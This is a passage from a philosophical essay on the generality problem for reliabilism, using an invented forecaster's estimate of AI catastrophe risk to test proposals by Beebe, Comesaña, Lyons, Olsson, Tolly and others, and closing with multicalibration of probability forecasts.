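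In Conee and Feldman's best example, Smith and Jones each see a leaf with a particular number of tiny notches around its edge, and each believes that the tree is an elm. Only elms have leaves like this. Smith knows what elms look like, whereas Jones believes in numerology and has decided the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches, divides by his "tree number", six, and gets nine. Only an elm would start either process, so both maximally specific types are thoroughly reliable, and by that measure Jones is as well justified as Smith.

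A reliabilist could answer that Jones relies on an unjustified belief about magic numbers, and that Goldman requires the beliefs used in an inference to be justified themselves. Conee and Feldman concede that this seems relevant, but point out that the rule for choosing types makes no use of it. They also give a simpler case without numerology. Jones sees features that only beeches have, and they prompt him to believe, for no good reason, that the tree is a beech. His lucky guess gets the same grade as an expert's judgement. To tell the two apart, a reliabilist needs a broader type that covers how Jones would do with other trees, which again raises the question of how broad the type should be.

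Another option is to use the type that appears in the best psychological explanation of the belief. Conee and Feldman doubt that any single explanation is best, because a narrow one may be better for some purposes and a broad one for others. There is also no reason to expect the types that are useful to psychologists to match differences in justification. On one theory of vision, for example, people sort objects first into broad categories and then into finer ones. Yet a person can know at a glance that an animal is a whale and be less well justified in believing that it is a mammal, even though the broader judgement might seem safer.

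Even without these objections, Alston's rule is hard to apply to Ana. She thought for some time, weighed arguments and combined several figures, and Alston largely leaves such extended deliberation to psychologists. He suggests that perhaps only the last step counts as forming the belief, but in Ana's case that would leave out nearly everything a reader wants to grade. The rule might work better for her estimate of 0.5 for losing control of AI, since a psychologist could show her other arguments and record her answers. If she said 0.5 whenever both sides seemed to have a point, that would be worth knowing, but her habit could still be described as splitting the difference, splitting the difference about AI, or answering 0.5 to these particular arguments.

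Conee and Feldman conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless, but others are less pessimistic. Lyons has since proposed a more detailed psychological rule in *Algorithm and Parameters*. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, Olsson (2011) argues that how far people agree about reliability is partly a question for experiments. Michael Bishop calls the generality problem "everybody's problem" in the title of a 2010 paper.

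### Six records for one forecast

Suppose Ana has scored well in forecasting tournaments. Someone collects past forecasts of about 10% whose outcomes are known and sorts them by six types, each of which also includes Ana's AI forecast. The figures are invented.

| Type | Forecasts of about 10% | Events that happened | Verdict on Ana's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own forecasts | 50 | 6 (12%) | about right |
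| Forecasts by people with high scores | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | about right |
| Forecasts over several decades | 40 | 2 (5%) | too high |
| Forecasts made by multiplying conditional probabilities | 200 | 50 (25%) | too low |
| Predictions of human extinction | 30 | 0 (0%) | too high |
| Forecasts from exactly Ana's inputs | 0 | none | no grade |

Ana's reasoning is the same in every row, but she is well calibrated if the reader groups her with high scorers, alarmist if he groups her with people predicting extinction, and complacent if he groups her with people multiplying conditional probabilities. Without a rule for choosing the row, a reader who already thinks that worries about AI are overblown can choose the extinction row, and one who shares those worries can choose the high scorers. Both can cite a genuine record, but each would be choosing the type to fit a result he already had in mind.

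Some of these records are better evidence than others. The row for extinction predictions would show 0% however good the predictions were, because nobody would be around to record one that came true. That 0% is therefore not evidence of bad calibration, even though the chance that none of 30 well-calibrated predictions at 10% would come true is only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, if the events are independent. The record for decades-long forecasts is small enough that a few more cases could change it a good deal.

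More data would not solve the generality problem, though. With a million forecasts in each of the first four rows, the percentages would be more exact, but there is no reason to expect them to become equal. High scorers might be well calibrated overall while people who multiply conditional probabilities set their figures too low. Ana's forecast belongs to both types, so the reader would still not know which fact to apply to it.

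He could combine the rows and look only at high scorers who predicted extinction several decades ahead by multiplying conditional probabilities. That would leave few or no cases, which brings back the Single Case Problem. It also would not remove the No-Distinction Problem, because the combined type would still include both people who spent a year on each probability and people who wrote down the first number that came to mind.

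### Similar events and similar forecasts

The reference class problem resembles the generality problem, and people often confuse the two. When Ana considers that no earlier technology has wiped out humanity, she is comparing a possible event with past events. She might have got a very different number by comparing it with past encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. Anyone who estimates AI risk from the frequency of past events, as some researchers have done, has to choose which kind of past event to use. The six rows in the table instead compare her act of forecasting with past acts of forecasting.

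Hájek finds the reference class problem in frequentism and in versions of four other interpretations of probability: classical, which counts equally possible cases; logical; propensity, which concerns a set-up's tendency to produce an outcome; and subjectivist, which identifies probabilities with credences.

Ana still faces the problem if her 10% is only a credence. If anything besides her own opinions is to guide that credence, she must decide which facts about the past should guide it. Devanesan argues that, for individual cases in general, treating probabilities as credences does not solve the problem, because the hard part is knowing which objective considerations ought to constrain them. Statistical methods can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, as Roth and Tolbert argue, but these methods can't solve it for a single case.

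Answering one of the two questions does not always answer the other. Suppose a drum contains 1,000 balls, of which 100 are red. A machine mixes them thoroughly and draws one, and over 50,000 past draws it has drawn a red ball 10% of the time. The reference class for the next draw is easy to choose. It is the past draws from this drum, and the probability of red is 10%.

Ben, who knows nothing about the record, glances at the drum, guesses that about one ball in ten is red and announces a 10% chance. His number is right, but he may not have reached it by a good method. Suppose that when people judge proportions at a glance and say 10%, the event happens 18% of the time, but that when they do so with balls of two colours in plain view, it happens 10% of the time. (These figures are invented too.) Ben's forecast belongs to both types. We can learn from the drum's record how often red comes up,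 but not which type to grade Ben by, because the record contains no forecasts. A reader who graded Ben by the drum alone would have to give the same grade to someone who got 10% from a horoscope.

Neither question has an agreed answer in Ana's case. Settling on a reference class for AI catastrophes would at least give readers a figure to compare with hers, but it would not show whether she had reasoned well.

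### Which years count, and where a process begins

Even if everyone agreed on the process type, its reliability might change over time. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives the example of forecasting storms from observations. These forecasts are accurate more often now that people have better instruments, and they may become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. To say whether the process is reliable, a reliabilist has to decide which years count. Frise calls this the temporality problem.

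Ana faces the generality problem as soon as she extends a trend. Suppose people extrapolated trends in AI 100 times before 2012 and were right 30 times, and have done so 100 times since and been right 80 times. The success rate is 80% for the recent period and 55% for the whole history. Alston's standard does not settle which rate to use, because he counts how a process would do in the sort of situations people typically encounter and allows that what is typical can shift over time.

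If a process's reliability depends on all its uses, past and future, then future events can affect which beliefs are justified today. Frise imagines a future in which most people live inside machines that feed them false experiences. Perception would then produce more false beliefs than true ones over the whole of history, so it would be unreliable, and beliefs based on it would be unjustified even today. Someone who was sure both of reliabilism and that her perceptual beliefs are justified could therefore deduce, by reasoning alone, that no such future is coming. Counting only uses within a short period around the present avoids most of these problems, but Frise thinks any such period would be arbitrary. Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, disputes that any of this is a new reason to reject reliabilism.

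A similar difficulty is deciding which inputs to count. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) considers a person who bases beliefs on the output of an AI system that is typically reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs. He argues that reliabilists should not count all possible cases, and that existing solutions to the generality problem imply that choosing a narrower process type would not help.

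Weatherson's temporal problem concerns how long a process is, not when people use it. He imagines travelling from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. His last step completes both a walk from the subway, which he is good at, and a journey from Michigan, which he often gets wrong because he is bad at reaching the airport on time. It makes no sense to ask whether his arrival was reliable without saying where the process began.

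A belief can also result from several processes at once. Ana's 10% results from a short process, multiplying three numbers, and from a longer one that began when she started reading about AI. Goldman can handle this case because he requires the three numbers to be justified separately. But that requirement doesn't solve the case of Roxanne and her fuel gauge. If the gauge is good, each of her steps is reliable, including the last, in which she deduces that the gauge was right this time, but the whole process of checking a gauge against itself is unreliable. Her conclusion therefore results from a reliable short process and an unreliable long one, and a reliabilist who has assigned a type to each still has to say which one determines whether the conclusion is justified.

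## Proposals for a single relevant type

Conee and Feldman thought that only a new idea about types could save reliabilism. Several philosophers have since proposed rules that would give each belief exactly one type. They tested these rules mostly on beliefs about trees, ducks and other visible things, so we should check how the rules apply to Ana.

### Beebe's statistical rule

In 2004 James Beebe proposed a two-part rule. The first part draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who thought that a full explanation of an information-processing system must cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure. Beebe ignores the physical mechanism, because different brains can run the same procedure. He requires all members of a relevant type to solve the same problem by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. This excludes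 "forming a belief by sight" as a relevant type, since people use sight to solve many problems in many ways.

Dutant and Olsson (2013) explain in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* why too many types still meet Beebe's requirement. If a way of recognizing maples meets it, so does recognizing maples in that way on a Wednesday, because every member of the narrower type also belongs to the wider one.

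The second part of the rule uses statistics to remove such pointless details. A factor *F* is statistically relevant to a type *T* if adding it changes the share of true beliefs, that is, if

P(true belief | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | *T*).

A type is homogeneous if no further factor is statistically relevant to it. Beebe's relevant type is the broadest homogeneous type that also meets the requirement about problems and procedures.

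Suppose people make 400 yes-or-no forecasts by extending a trend, all using the same procedure. The figures are invented.

| Forecasts made by extending a trend | Number | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Up to a year ahead | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| More than a year ahead | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Made from Monday to Wednesday | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Made on other days | 200 | 140 | 70% |
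| Up to a year ahead, made from Monday to Wednesday | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Up to a year ahead, made on other days | 100 | 90 | 90% |

If someone makes a trend forecast on a Tuesday about next spring, a reader grading it starts with the 70% rate for trend forecasts and moves to 90% because the forecast is for less than a year ahead. The time horizon is statistically relevant because it changes the rate, unlike the weekday, which leaves it at 90%. The relevant type is therefore trend forecasts up to a year ahead.

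The rule also puts close looks at a mountain goat and distant glimpses of one into different types, because distance affects how often people are right. It meets Conee and Feldman's requirement that nobody should have to judge the evidence first. Goldman thought the proposal was one of the more interesting ones but wondered whether the splitting would always end in a suitable type.

### Sorting beliefs into true and false

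Dutant and Olsson proved that if the splitting ends, it ends in types with a success rate of either 100% or 0%. The 400 forecasts, for example, can be divided into the 280 that were right and the 120 that were wrong. The hit rate is 100% in one group and 0% in the other, so this division is statistically relevant, and Beebe's rule doesn't forbid it. The 180 right and 20 wrong forecasts in the short-range type can be divided in the same way, as can any type that includes both true and false beliefs, so no such type is homogeneous. If Beebe's rule assigns a belief any type at all, a true belief therefore gets a type with a perfect record, even if it came from wishful thinking, and a false belief gets one with the worst possible record, however careful the reasoning.

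Sorting forecasts by outcome turns grading by method into grading by outcome. It also means that probability forecasts such as Ana's can be well calibrated only if they are 0% or 100%. Events given a 10% chance always happen in one group and never happen in the other, so a 10% forecast is badly calibrated in both.

Dutant and Olsson consider several repairs. One is to count a factor only if it moves the success rate across the line between reliable and unreliable. Suppose the line is 80% and trend forecasts as a whole fall below it. The correct ones have a success rate of 100%, so sorting by outcome still counts, and a correct forecast can never belong to an unreliable type. Ignoring factors that change the rate only slightly also fails, because sorting by outcome always produces at least one group whose rate differs from the original by 50 points or more.

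A more natural repair is to ban sorting by outcome. Beebe took his idea from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who used it to choose reference classes and included such a ban. Suppose someone draws coloured balls from an urn and wants to know the probability of red. Salmon lets her single out every third draw, or every draw made with the left hand, but not the draws of red balls, because she can only pick those out by referring to the colour drawn.

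The ban stops the proof, but a modified version of Smith's story shows that the rule is still flawed. Suppose Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is often wrong, and his belief about the tree outside is unjustified even if it is true. But he does much better when there are maples nearby, so "near maples" is statistically relevant, and it is not obviously a restatement of the outcome. With that factor added, his careless habit may count as reliable. Dutant and Olsson attribute the problem to Salmon's purpose, which was to find the probability of a single event. That purpose justifies including everything settled beforehand that affects the result. Smith's surroundings affect how likely he is to be right on this occasion, but they don't make him better at recognizing trees.

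The difficulty of controlling advanced AI plays the same part in Ana's case as the maples do in Smith's. It affects whether there will be a catastrophe, and a reader can define it without mentioning the outcome. Her grade will therefore depend on a fact about AI that she did not know, although the reader wanted to find out how well she used the information she had.

Dutant and Olsson also try admitting only natural kinds, meaning categories that appear in laws of nature. This probably excludes "near maples", but psychology, neurology and chemistry classify the same event in different ways. A combined category such as "this psychological process with that neurological feature" may not appear in the laws of any science.

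Their other main objection is that Beebe's rule can select two types at once. Suppose trend forecasts are right if they look less than a year ahead or if the forecaster has checked the data, and wrong otherwise. A short-range forecast from checked data then belongs to two homogeneous types, neither of which contains the other. This objection seems less serious, because the two types must have the same success rate. The forecasts that belong to both form a subtype of each, and since both types are homogeneous, that subtype has the same success rate as each of them. It therefore doesn't matter which type the reader uses. Dutant and Olsson mention that several types would be enough if they were all reliable or all unreliable.

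### Kampa's repair and Tolly's reply

Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, accepts that Beebe's rule collapses but thinks one extra condition can save it. A narrower type counts only if its members solve a narrower problem, use a narrower procedure or run on a narrower kind of system. Restricting a type to uses on a particular date, or to uses that produced true beliefs, doesn't meet this condition. Suppose people use a procedure five times and get three true beliefs and two false ones. If the problem, procedure and system are the same each time, all five uses belong to one type with a success rate of 60%. Beebe's rule would have assigned a success rate of 100% to the three uses that produced true beliefs and 0% to the other two.

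Kampa argues that the new condition can take account of the surroundings, because a problem is partly defined by its inputs. Suppose Smith sees a duck on a clear day and Jones sees one on a foggy day. Smith's belief is better justified, although the weather is not part of anybody's mind. According to Kampa, the fog gives Jones different visual inputs, so the two are solving different problems.

Tolly (2019) replies in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that Kampa's rule either makes types far too narrow or fails to clarify what reliabilism implies, depending on how one interprets it. The duck example may illustrate this. If every difference in input creates a new problem, every view of every duck can have its own type. Smith's view near some maples will also differ from his view elsewhere, so the factor that caused trouble for Beebe may come back. If only some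 differences count, Kampa has to specify which ones.

Kampa's partial answer is to divide inputs only as finely as the person's own concepts do. Someone who cannot tell mauve from purple gets the same input from both. This may keep the types for beliefs about ducks reasonably broad, but Ana has concepts that let her describe her evidence in great detail. If her inputs were divided that finely, her type would again contain no past cases.

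A reader who divides them less finely still has to decide which problem Ana was solving. She may have been estimating the chance of a disaster, of something unprecedented, or of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Dutant and Olsson raise the same difficulty for Beebe, since Smith might be identifying a species, identifying this tree's species, or finding out whether there are any maples nearby. Kampa's condition correctly excludes the weekday on which Ana made her forecast, but nobody proposed grading her by weekday. Her readers would argue about whether to compare her with people who forecast disasters or with people who forecast new technology, and the condition doesn't settle that.

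### Content and evidence

Beebe and Kampa try to find the right degree of detail by statistics. Comesaña (2006), in *A well-founded solution to the generality problem*, sets it directly, defining each type by the content of a belief and the evidence on which the person bases it. Smith's type might be believing that there is a maple nearby on the basis of how the tree looks. It leaves out the window and the weekday because she doesn't base her belief on them. The rule also puts Aafira's and Halim's forecasts of sunshine into different types, because she bases hers on past weather and he bases his on liking sunshine.

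Comesaña needs an account of basing a belief on evidence, and he borrows one from Conee and Feldman. As evidentialists, they also need one to distinguish people who believe something because of good evidence from people who have good evidence but believe it for some other reason. He argues that if they can legitimately use the idea of basing in their theory, he can use it in his.

Including a belief's content in the type causes trouble when the belief could not have been false. In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch (2018) imagines that Susan believes Shakespeare was Francis Bacon because her friend Carmen, who loves conspiracy theories, told her so. If Carmen happens to be right, Shakespeare and Bacon could not have been two people, so believing on her word that they were one person can never lead to error. Baker-Hytch uses the case against theories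 on which a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong, but it seems to count against Comesaña's types as well. In *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, Matheson (2015) argues that Comesaña's rule fails to solve the problem and brings reliabilism new "damning verdicts", and that evidentialism faces no parallel difficulty.

Kelly Becker, developing a suggestion of Goldman's, instead excludes the belief's content from the type. On this rule, the relevant type is the narrowest process that helped cause the belief and can be described without mentioning what the belief is about. Susan's type is then something like trusting Carmen, which has a poor record.

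The two rules assign Ana's forecast to very different types. Under Comesaña's rule, the type is giving 10% to an AI catastrophe by 2100 on exactly her grounds. This is close to what Tang and Pettigrew assessed, but it has no past cases. Under Becker's rule, the type cannot mention AI catastrophes, so her forecasts on other subjects may count and there may be a record to check. But that record could be misleading, because people often forecast some subjects better than others.

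### The algorithm and its settings

Lyons describes processes by how the mind carries them out. For him, the relevant type is the complete algorithm behind a belief, together with the values of all the parameters that causally affected it. An algorithm is a detailed procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. A parameter is a psychological variable that systematically affects the processing; an example might be how much attention someone is paying.

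Lyons's proposal deals well with Conee and Feldman's objection that even a detailed type can include the judgements of people who are drunk. If drink changes how people process what they see, Lyons can put their drunken judgements in a separate type. He can also leave out the presence of maples, since it is not a psychological variable, and he does not have to sort beliefs by whether they are true.

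The rule also looks promising for Jones the numerologist, since dividing by a "tree number" is a different algorithm from recognizing an elm. If his algorithm also covers other leaves, he would do badly with them.

Lyons acknowledges that his types are far removed from everyday ones and from those in much of the epistemology literature. Ana cannot report her algorithm, and nobody can work it out from what she says about her forecast. This need not count against his theory of justification. Feldman himself wrote in 1985 that a solution to the generality problem need not provide a practical way of identifying types, but a reader who wants to grade Ana's forecast does need one.

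Above all, he would have to learn how she arrived at her 0.5 for losing control of AI. Her record on elections is relevant if she weighs arguments about AI with the same algorithm she uses for arguments about elections, because the arguments are then only inputs. If she reasons differently about AI, that record may not be relevant. A psychologist could in principle find out which is true, so this is at least a better question than which label sounds right. But two people with the same algorithm and parameters would get the same grade even if one had read good research and the other nonsense. To grade them differently, a reliabilist has to keep Goldman's separate requirement that the inputs be justified.

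### Descriptions that people agree on

Ana's readers cannot see her algorithm, but they can describe what she did in ordinary words. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, argues that people tend to agree on such descriptions even when nobody suggests one. He expects that most people shown a picture of Wilma looking at a tree in daylight will think of her as "seeing a tree", not as "perceiving" or as "seeing clearly in bright sunlight".

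He bases this on 1976 research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues. People find it more natural to call something a chair than furniture or a kitchen chair, and they recognize it faster as a chair. According to Rosch, this is because people want categories that are broad but still informative. If they know that something is a chair, they know that it has a seat and that they can sit on it. They learn almost nothing from "furniture", and little more from "kitchen chair" than from "chair". The broadest categories whose members share a cluster of such attributes are called basic-level categories. Olsson thinks that "seeing" is also a basic-level category, and that reliability for most practical purposes is one of the attributes people associate with it.

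Olsson describes an experiment to test the idea. Two groups watch about twenty film clips in which someone comes to believe something. One group says whether each person's belief is justified, and the other says whether the person acquired it reliably. The groups are separate so that answers to one question don't influence answers to the other, and the instructions don't hint at any type. On Olsson's reading, Conee and Feldman must predict that people will agree about justification but not about reliability, because no type stands out until somebody mentions it.

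Martin Jönsson has carried out experiments along these lines. Olsson reports that people agreed significantly about how to describe the processes, with 100% agreement on some examples. Their judgements of a process's reliability also correlated strongly with their judgements of how justified the belief was. Jönsson designed the experiments so that the order of the examples could not affect the results. The examples were all from everyday life, and Olsson does not give the number of participants or the size of the correlation.

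These results count against the claim that people have definite views about justification but none about reliability. They don't show that the processes are as reliable as people think. Olsson also says that he is describing how people choose types, and that he has no method for finding the correct type when people disagree.

Goldman raised a problem for the proposal. John sees Susan across the street, but something partly blocks his view. Seeing is reliable and partly blocked seeing is not, but partly blocked seeing is reliable again if the person's face is in full view. If the type is always "seeing", John gets a good grade even when he can't see Susan's face. Olsson therefore revised the rule. The reader first finds the most specific category that anyone has brought up, checks whether it is reliable, and then uses the broadest category with the same verdict. This gives the right answers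 about Susan, but the most specific category now settles the grade, and the basic level only supplies a simpler name for it. Someone still has to decide how specific to be, and Olsson replies that in practice people soon stop coming up with finer categories.

People might not agree so readily on how to classify Ana's method. Multiplying her three figures looks like calculating, which most people would call reliable, but choosing 0.5 because it seems right looks like guessing, which they would call unreliable. They might all agree that she was predicting the future, but that covers both weather forecasts and stock tips, so "predicting" is a broad category like "furniture" rather than a more specific one like "chair". Readers who are worried about AI may prefer to say that she worked out the risk, and others that she was speculating.

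Psychologists could repeat Jönsson's experiment with Ana's account in place of the film clips. But even if everyone gave the same description, their agreement would count for less than it does in Wilma's case, because people have spent their lives finding out whether the things they seemed to see were really there and have no comparable experience of forecasts about AI catastrophes.

### A historian's evidence

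All these proposals assume that some type would give the right verdict and that a rule could pick it out. Baker-Hytch denies that there is such a type for beliefs that people reach by complex inference to the best explanation, in which they look for the hypothesis that best accounts for a detailed body of evidence. He argues that even someone free to choose any type would not find a suitable one for these beliefs. He thinks most scientific, philosophical and historical beliefs are of this kind.

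His example is a historian called Richard, who concludes that King Alberich freed a people called the Mythrians from slavery. Richard has four pieces of evidence:

- A careful chronicler wrote that the Mythrians were freed at about that time and settled in the region of Dorn.
- Coins and pots found in Dorn show a king and the words "We thank Alberich".
- Another chronicler complained that Alberich gave away the kingdom's most valuable commodities.
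- A pamphlet of the period calls Mythrian bodies "our commodities".

This is excellent evidence, and Richard's conclusion is true. But an assassin had nearly killed Alberich before he could free anyone. If the assassin had succeeded, the slaves would have revolted, and many would have escaped to Dorn. Richard would then have found monuments to freedom there, a chronicle saying that the Mythrians had gained their freedom, and an inscription on Alberich's tomb saying that his life's purpose was to free them. He would have drawn the same conclusion from this moderately good evidence and been wrong.

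If the type doesn't mention particular pieces of evidence, Baker-Hytch says, the narrowest one available is something like inferring the best explanation from remains in Dorn and manuscripts of the period. Richard uses this process in both situations, so his belief gets the same grade whether the evidence is excellent or only moderately good. If the type does mention the four pieces of evidence, it applies only where history left exactly those traces, and a slightly different history would have left others. Baker-Hytch doubts that calling a process reliable over so small a range means anything. He compares it to judging whether a car starts reliably by testing it only in a garage, at 18 to 22°C, just after a mechanic has checked it.

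Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe usually involve inferences of this kind. The forecaster looks for the best explanation of how AI systems have improved and behaved so far, then considers what it implies for the future. Baker-Hytch's objection to broad types therefore applies. Carl, another invented forecaster, also settled on 10%, but after only glancing at one graph and reading one article. He should not get the same grade as Ana, yet the type "forecasting from AI trends, arguments about control and the history of technology" covers them both.

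His objection to narrow types doesn't apply as easily to Ana's case. Richard's evidence consists of traces left by the events he is investigating, so changing those events changes the evidence. Ana's evidence comes before the event, so the same trend, arguments and history could lead to a catastrophe or to a safe century, as they did in the 1,000 invented worlds. That range of outcomes is wide enough for it to make sense to ask about reliability.

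Apart from lacking any record, the narrow type is faulty in her case because it would grade her number more than her reasoning. Someone who had all her evidence but drew 10% from a hat would be exactly as well calibrated over those worlds.

There may be useful types between Baker-Hytch's two extremes. The coins record thanks for something Alberich did, while the tomb records only what he hoped to do. A reliabilist could group inferences from expressions of thanks separately from inferences from statements of intention, and check which are right more often, without mentioning Alberich. She could also sort forecasters by how many independent sources they used, or by whether they looked for objections to their own view. Both features might separate Ana from Carl, and both are present in many forecasts on questions whose outcomes are now known. So it doesn't follow that no type can distinguish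 good evidence from bad. But evidence has many features of this kind, and the reliabilist still needs a rule for choosing among them.

Baker-Hytch suggests that reliabilists may instead have to limit their theory to simple beliefs, such as those formed by checking a clock. They could then still approve of Ana's multiplication, but their theory would not cover her 0.5.

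## Requiring accuracy under many descriptions at once

On all these proposals, each belief has a single relevant type. Perhaps there isn't one, and a good process has to be reliable under several descriptions at once. Long-range forecasts and forecasts made by multiplying probabilities would then both need good records for Ana's forecast to qualify, and no reader could pick only the description that suits him.

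Wunderlich (2003), in *Vector reliability*, proposed an early version of this idea, in which every type that a process belongs to helps determine how justified the belief is. He does not defend a particular way of combining the types into one grade, but points reliabilists to work in ethics on comparing outcomes for many people without adding up their welfare. The simplest rule of that kind would rank one method above another if the first does at least as well under every description and better under some. But this rule does not rank the methods in the cases where readers need a ranking, such as when one is better at long-range questions and the other at questions about technology.

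### Broad and narrow types together

Tolly offers a more definite rule in a 2019 article in *Synthese*. He starts from Comesaña's types, which pair a belief's content with the evidence for it, but assigns several pairs to each belief. One pair is exact, and the others are looser and also cover similar contents and evidence. On this view, which he calls multi-type evidential reliabilism, a person knows something only if the process behind the belief is reliable at each of these levels of detail.

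Tolly's argument rests on cases in which a narrow type is reliable but the believer seems to lack knowledge. In one, a woman can recognize one exact shade of red but misjudges every other shade. She sees a barn of that shade and gets its colour right. If the type is judging that something has this shade because it looks that way, her record is excellent. Tolly thinks she still lacks knowledge, because she is so bad at the broader task of judging shades by eye. Under his rule, Susan, who trusted her friend Carmen about Shakespeare, also lacks knowledge, because she would often be wrong if she believed Carmen's theories about other authors.

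Not every weakness in a person's judgement counts against a belief. Jim correctly judges that an object is a particular shade of orange, but he is very bad at judging shades of violet. This doesn't count against his belief about the orange object if he lives on a planet where violet things are rare. But if 80% of things there were violet, most of the colour judgements he could easily have made would be wrong, and Tolly concludes that Jim would not know the orange object's colour.

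The view's weakest point is its reliance on similarity. Tolly needs a measure of how alike two pairs of content and evidence are, and a limit on how different they can be before the broader type stops mattering. He leaves both open. Similarity might depend on the context in which people talk about knowledge, or on how the person understands the link between evidence and conclusion, or it might be impossible to analyze further. He replies that other reasonable theories also rely on similarity relations that nobody has spelled out, including the theory that believing something means being disposed to think and act in certain ways.

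That is a fair defence of an unfinished theory, but it doesn't help when people disagree about which things are similar. Everyone can see that one shade of red is like another, but Ana's readers would argue about whether her forecast belongs with forecasts of disasters or of new technology. They would also have to adapt the rule, since Tolly offers it as a condition on knowledge and Ana claims only a credence.

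### Calibration in every group

In computer science, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a similar requirement for probability forecasts. It aims to prevent a kind of unfairness in algorithms that make predictions about people. Suppose a lender's algorithm gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the community, but they harm the members who are well able to repay. The proposed requirement, multicalibration, demands calibration in many overlapping groups at once, including the well-qualified members if they can be identified from the data.

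The definition starts with a collection of groups and a tolerance α. A method is multicalibrated if, for every group *S* in the collection and every forecast value *v*,

|(share of events that happen among the cases in *S* given *v*) − *v*| ≤ α.

The formal version uses underlying probabilities, which observed frequencies approximate when there are enough cases. It leaves out a small fraction of each group because some values will have too few cases to check.

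Suppose a method assigned a 10% probability to each of 200 events, and 20 of them happened, so the overall frequency matches the forecasts exactly. Of the 200 events, 100 were about technology and 100 about politics, and 18 of the 20 that happened were about technology. The frequency was therefore 18% for technology and 2% for politics. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the method fails in both groups, but the two errors cancel out in the overall frequency.

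A gap like this probably isn't luck. If the technology events were independent and each really had a 10% chance, 18 or more of the 100 would happen only about 1% of the time. In a group of ten questions, two events would be very weak evidence of a real gap, because two or more would happen about 26% of the time.

To correct the method, a reader finds a group and a forecast value where it fails and moves those forecasts to the observed frequency. Here, raising the technology forecasts to 18% lowers the average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.0868, and then reducing the political forecasts to 2% lowers it to 0.0836. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that such a correction always lowers the score by the group's share of all cases times the square of the gap between forecast and observed frequency, which is 0.5 × 0.08² = 0.0032 for each correction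 here.

When groups overlap, one correction can make another necessary. Suppose that half the technology questions looked more than five years ahead, and that 12 of those 50 events happened, against 6 of the other 50. If long-range questions are also a group, the long-range technology forecasts now at 18% have to rise to 24%. The remaining technology forecasts are then still at 18%, but only 12% of those events happened, so these forecasts have to come down. The process still ends, because every correction lowers the Brier score by more than some minimum amount and the score cannot fall below 0. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show how to convert any method into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is lower or only slightly higher.

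### Choosing the groups

If any set of questions could count as a group, sorting the questions by outcome would defeat the requirement, as it did Beebe's rule. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore admit only groups that a fixed family of computations can pick out from the information available to the forecaster, such as all combinations of four features. They imagine an algorithm that forecasts rain in two cities, a year ahead, for ten winter days. It gives each day an 80% chance of rain in the first city and 20% in the second, and it rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's, but were given a much higher chance of rain. The complaint fails because nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

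The groups must also be large enough. In their general result, the number of resolved cases that is enough grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest share of all cases that a group may have. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and allowing groups a tenth as large multiplies it by about 32. A reader can therefore ask for calibration in a great many groups at little cost, but not in very small ones, and groups defined by several features soon become small. If four independent features each split 200 questions in half, each combination of all four contains about a dozen.

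This requirement comes closer than most single-type rules to what Conee and Feldman asked for. "Every large group definable by four features from this list" is a general rule, and a reader cannot improve Ana's grade by looking only at the high scorers, because all the other groups count. But someone has to write the list, and if it leaves out the subject of the question, the method that gave 10% to everything passes. An omission is easier to fix than a wrong choice of single type, since a critic can add the missing feature and test again, as long as there are resolved cases.

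Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a possible reason for choosing some groups over others. He calls forecasts calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. Someone who stands to lose the same amount from each of 200 events needs to know how many will happen, but not which ones. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated on every set of outcomes with equal utility, the policy with the higher expected utility actually brings more total utility. A reader could therefore group events by how much is at stake.

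This puts Ana's extinction forecast in a group by itself, because nothing else she forecasts has comparable stakes. With only one event in the group, the forecast can equal the number of events that happen only if it is 0% or 100%. Höltgen shows that approximately equal utilities are enough for approximately correct results, but no event with a known outcome is even roughly as bad as extinction.

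### Two models that disagree

Multicalibration does not pick out a single best method, because two methods can be calibrated in every chosen group and still disagree about many individual cases. Roth and colleagues found that the cases where the methods disagree can be used to form a new group, and that checking this group will show that at least one of the methods is wrong.

Suppose two models forecast 1,000 events and agree on all but 200, to which the first gives 10% and the second 30%. If 50 of the 200 happen, the frequency is 25%, so the first model is 15 points too low and the second 5 points too high. The first has the larger error, so its owner raises those forecasts to 25%, which lowers its Brier score by 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. The models now differ by only 5 points on these events, which counts as agreement if the two sides had decided to ignore differences of up to 10 points. When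 each model is higher on some of the disputed events, the procedure splits them by which model is higher and corrects the largest error it finds in either group. There is always an error to correct, because the two models' average forecasts differ within each group and the frequency can't equal both.

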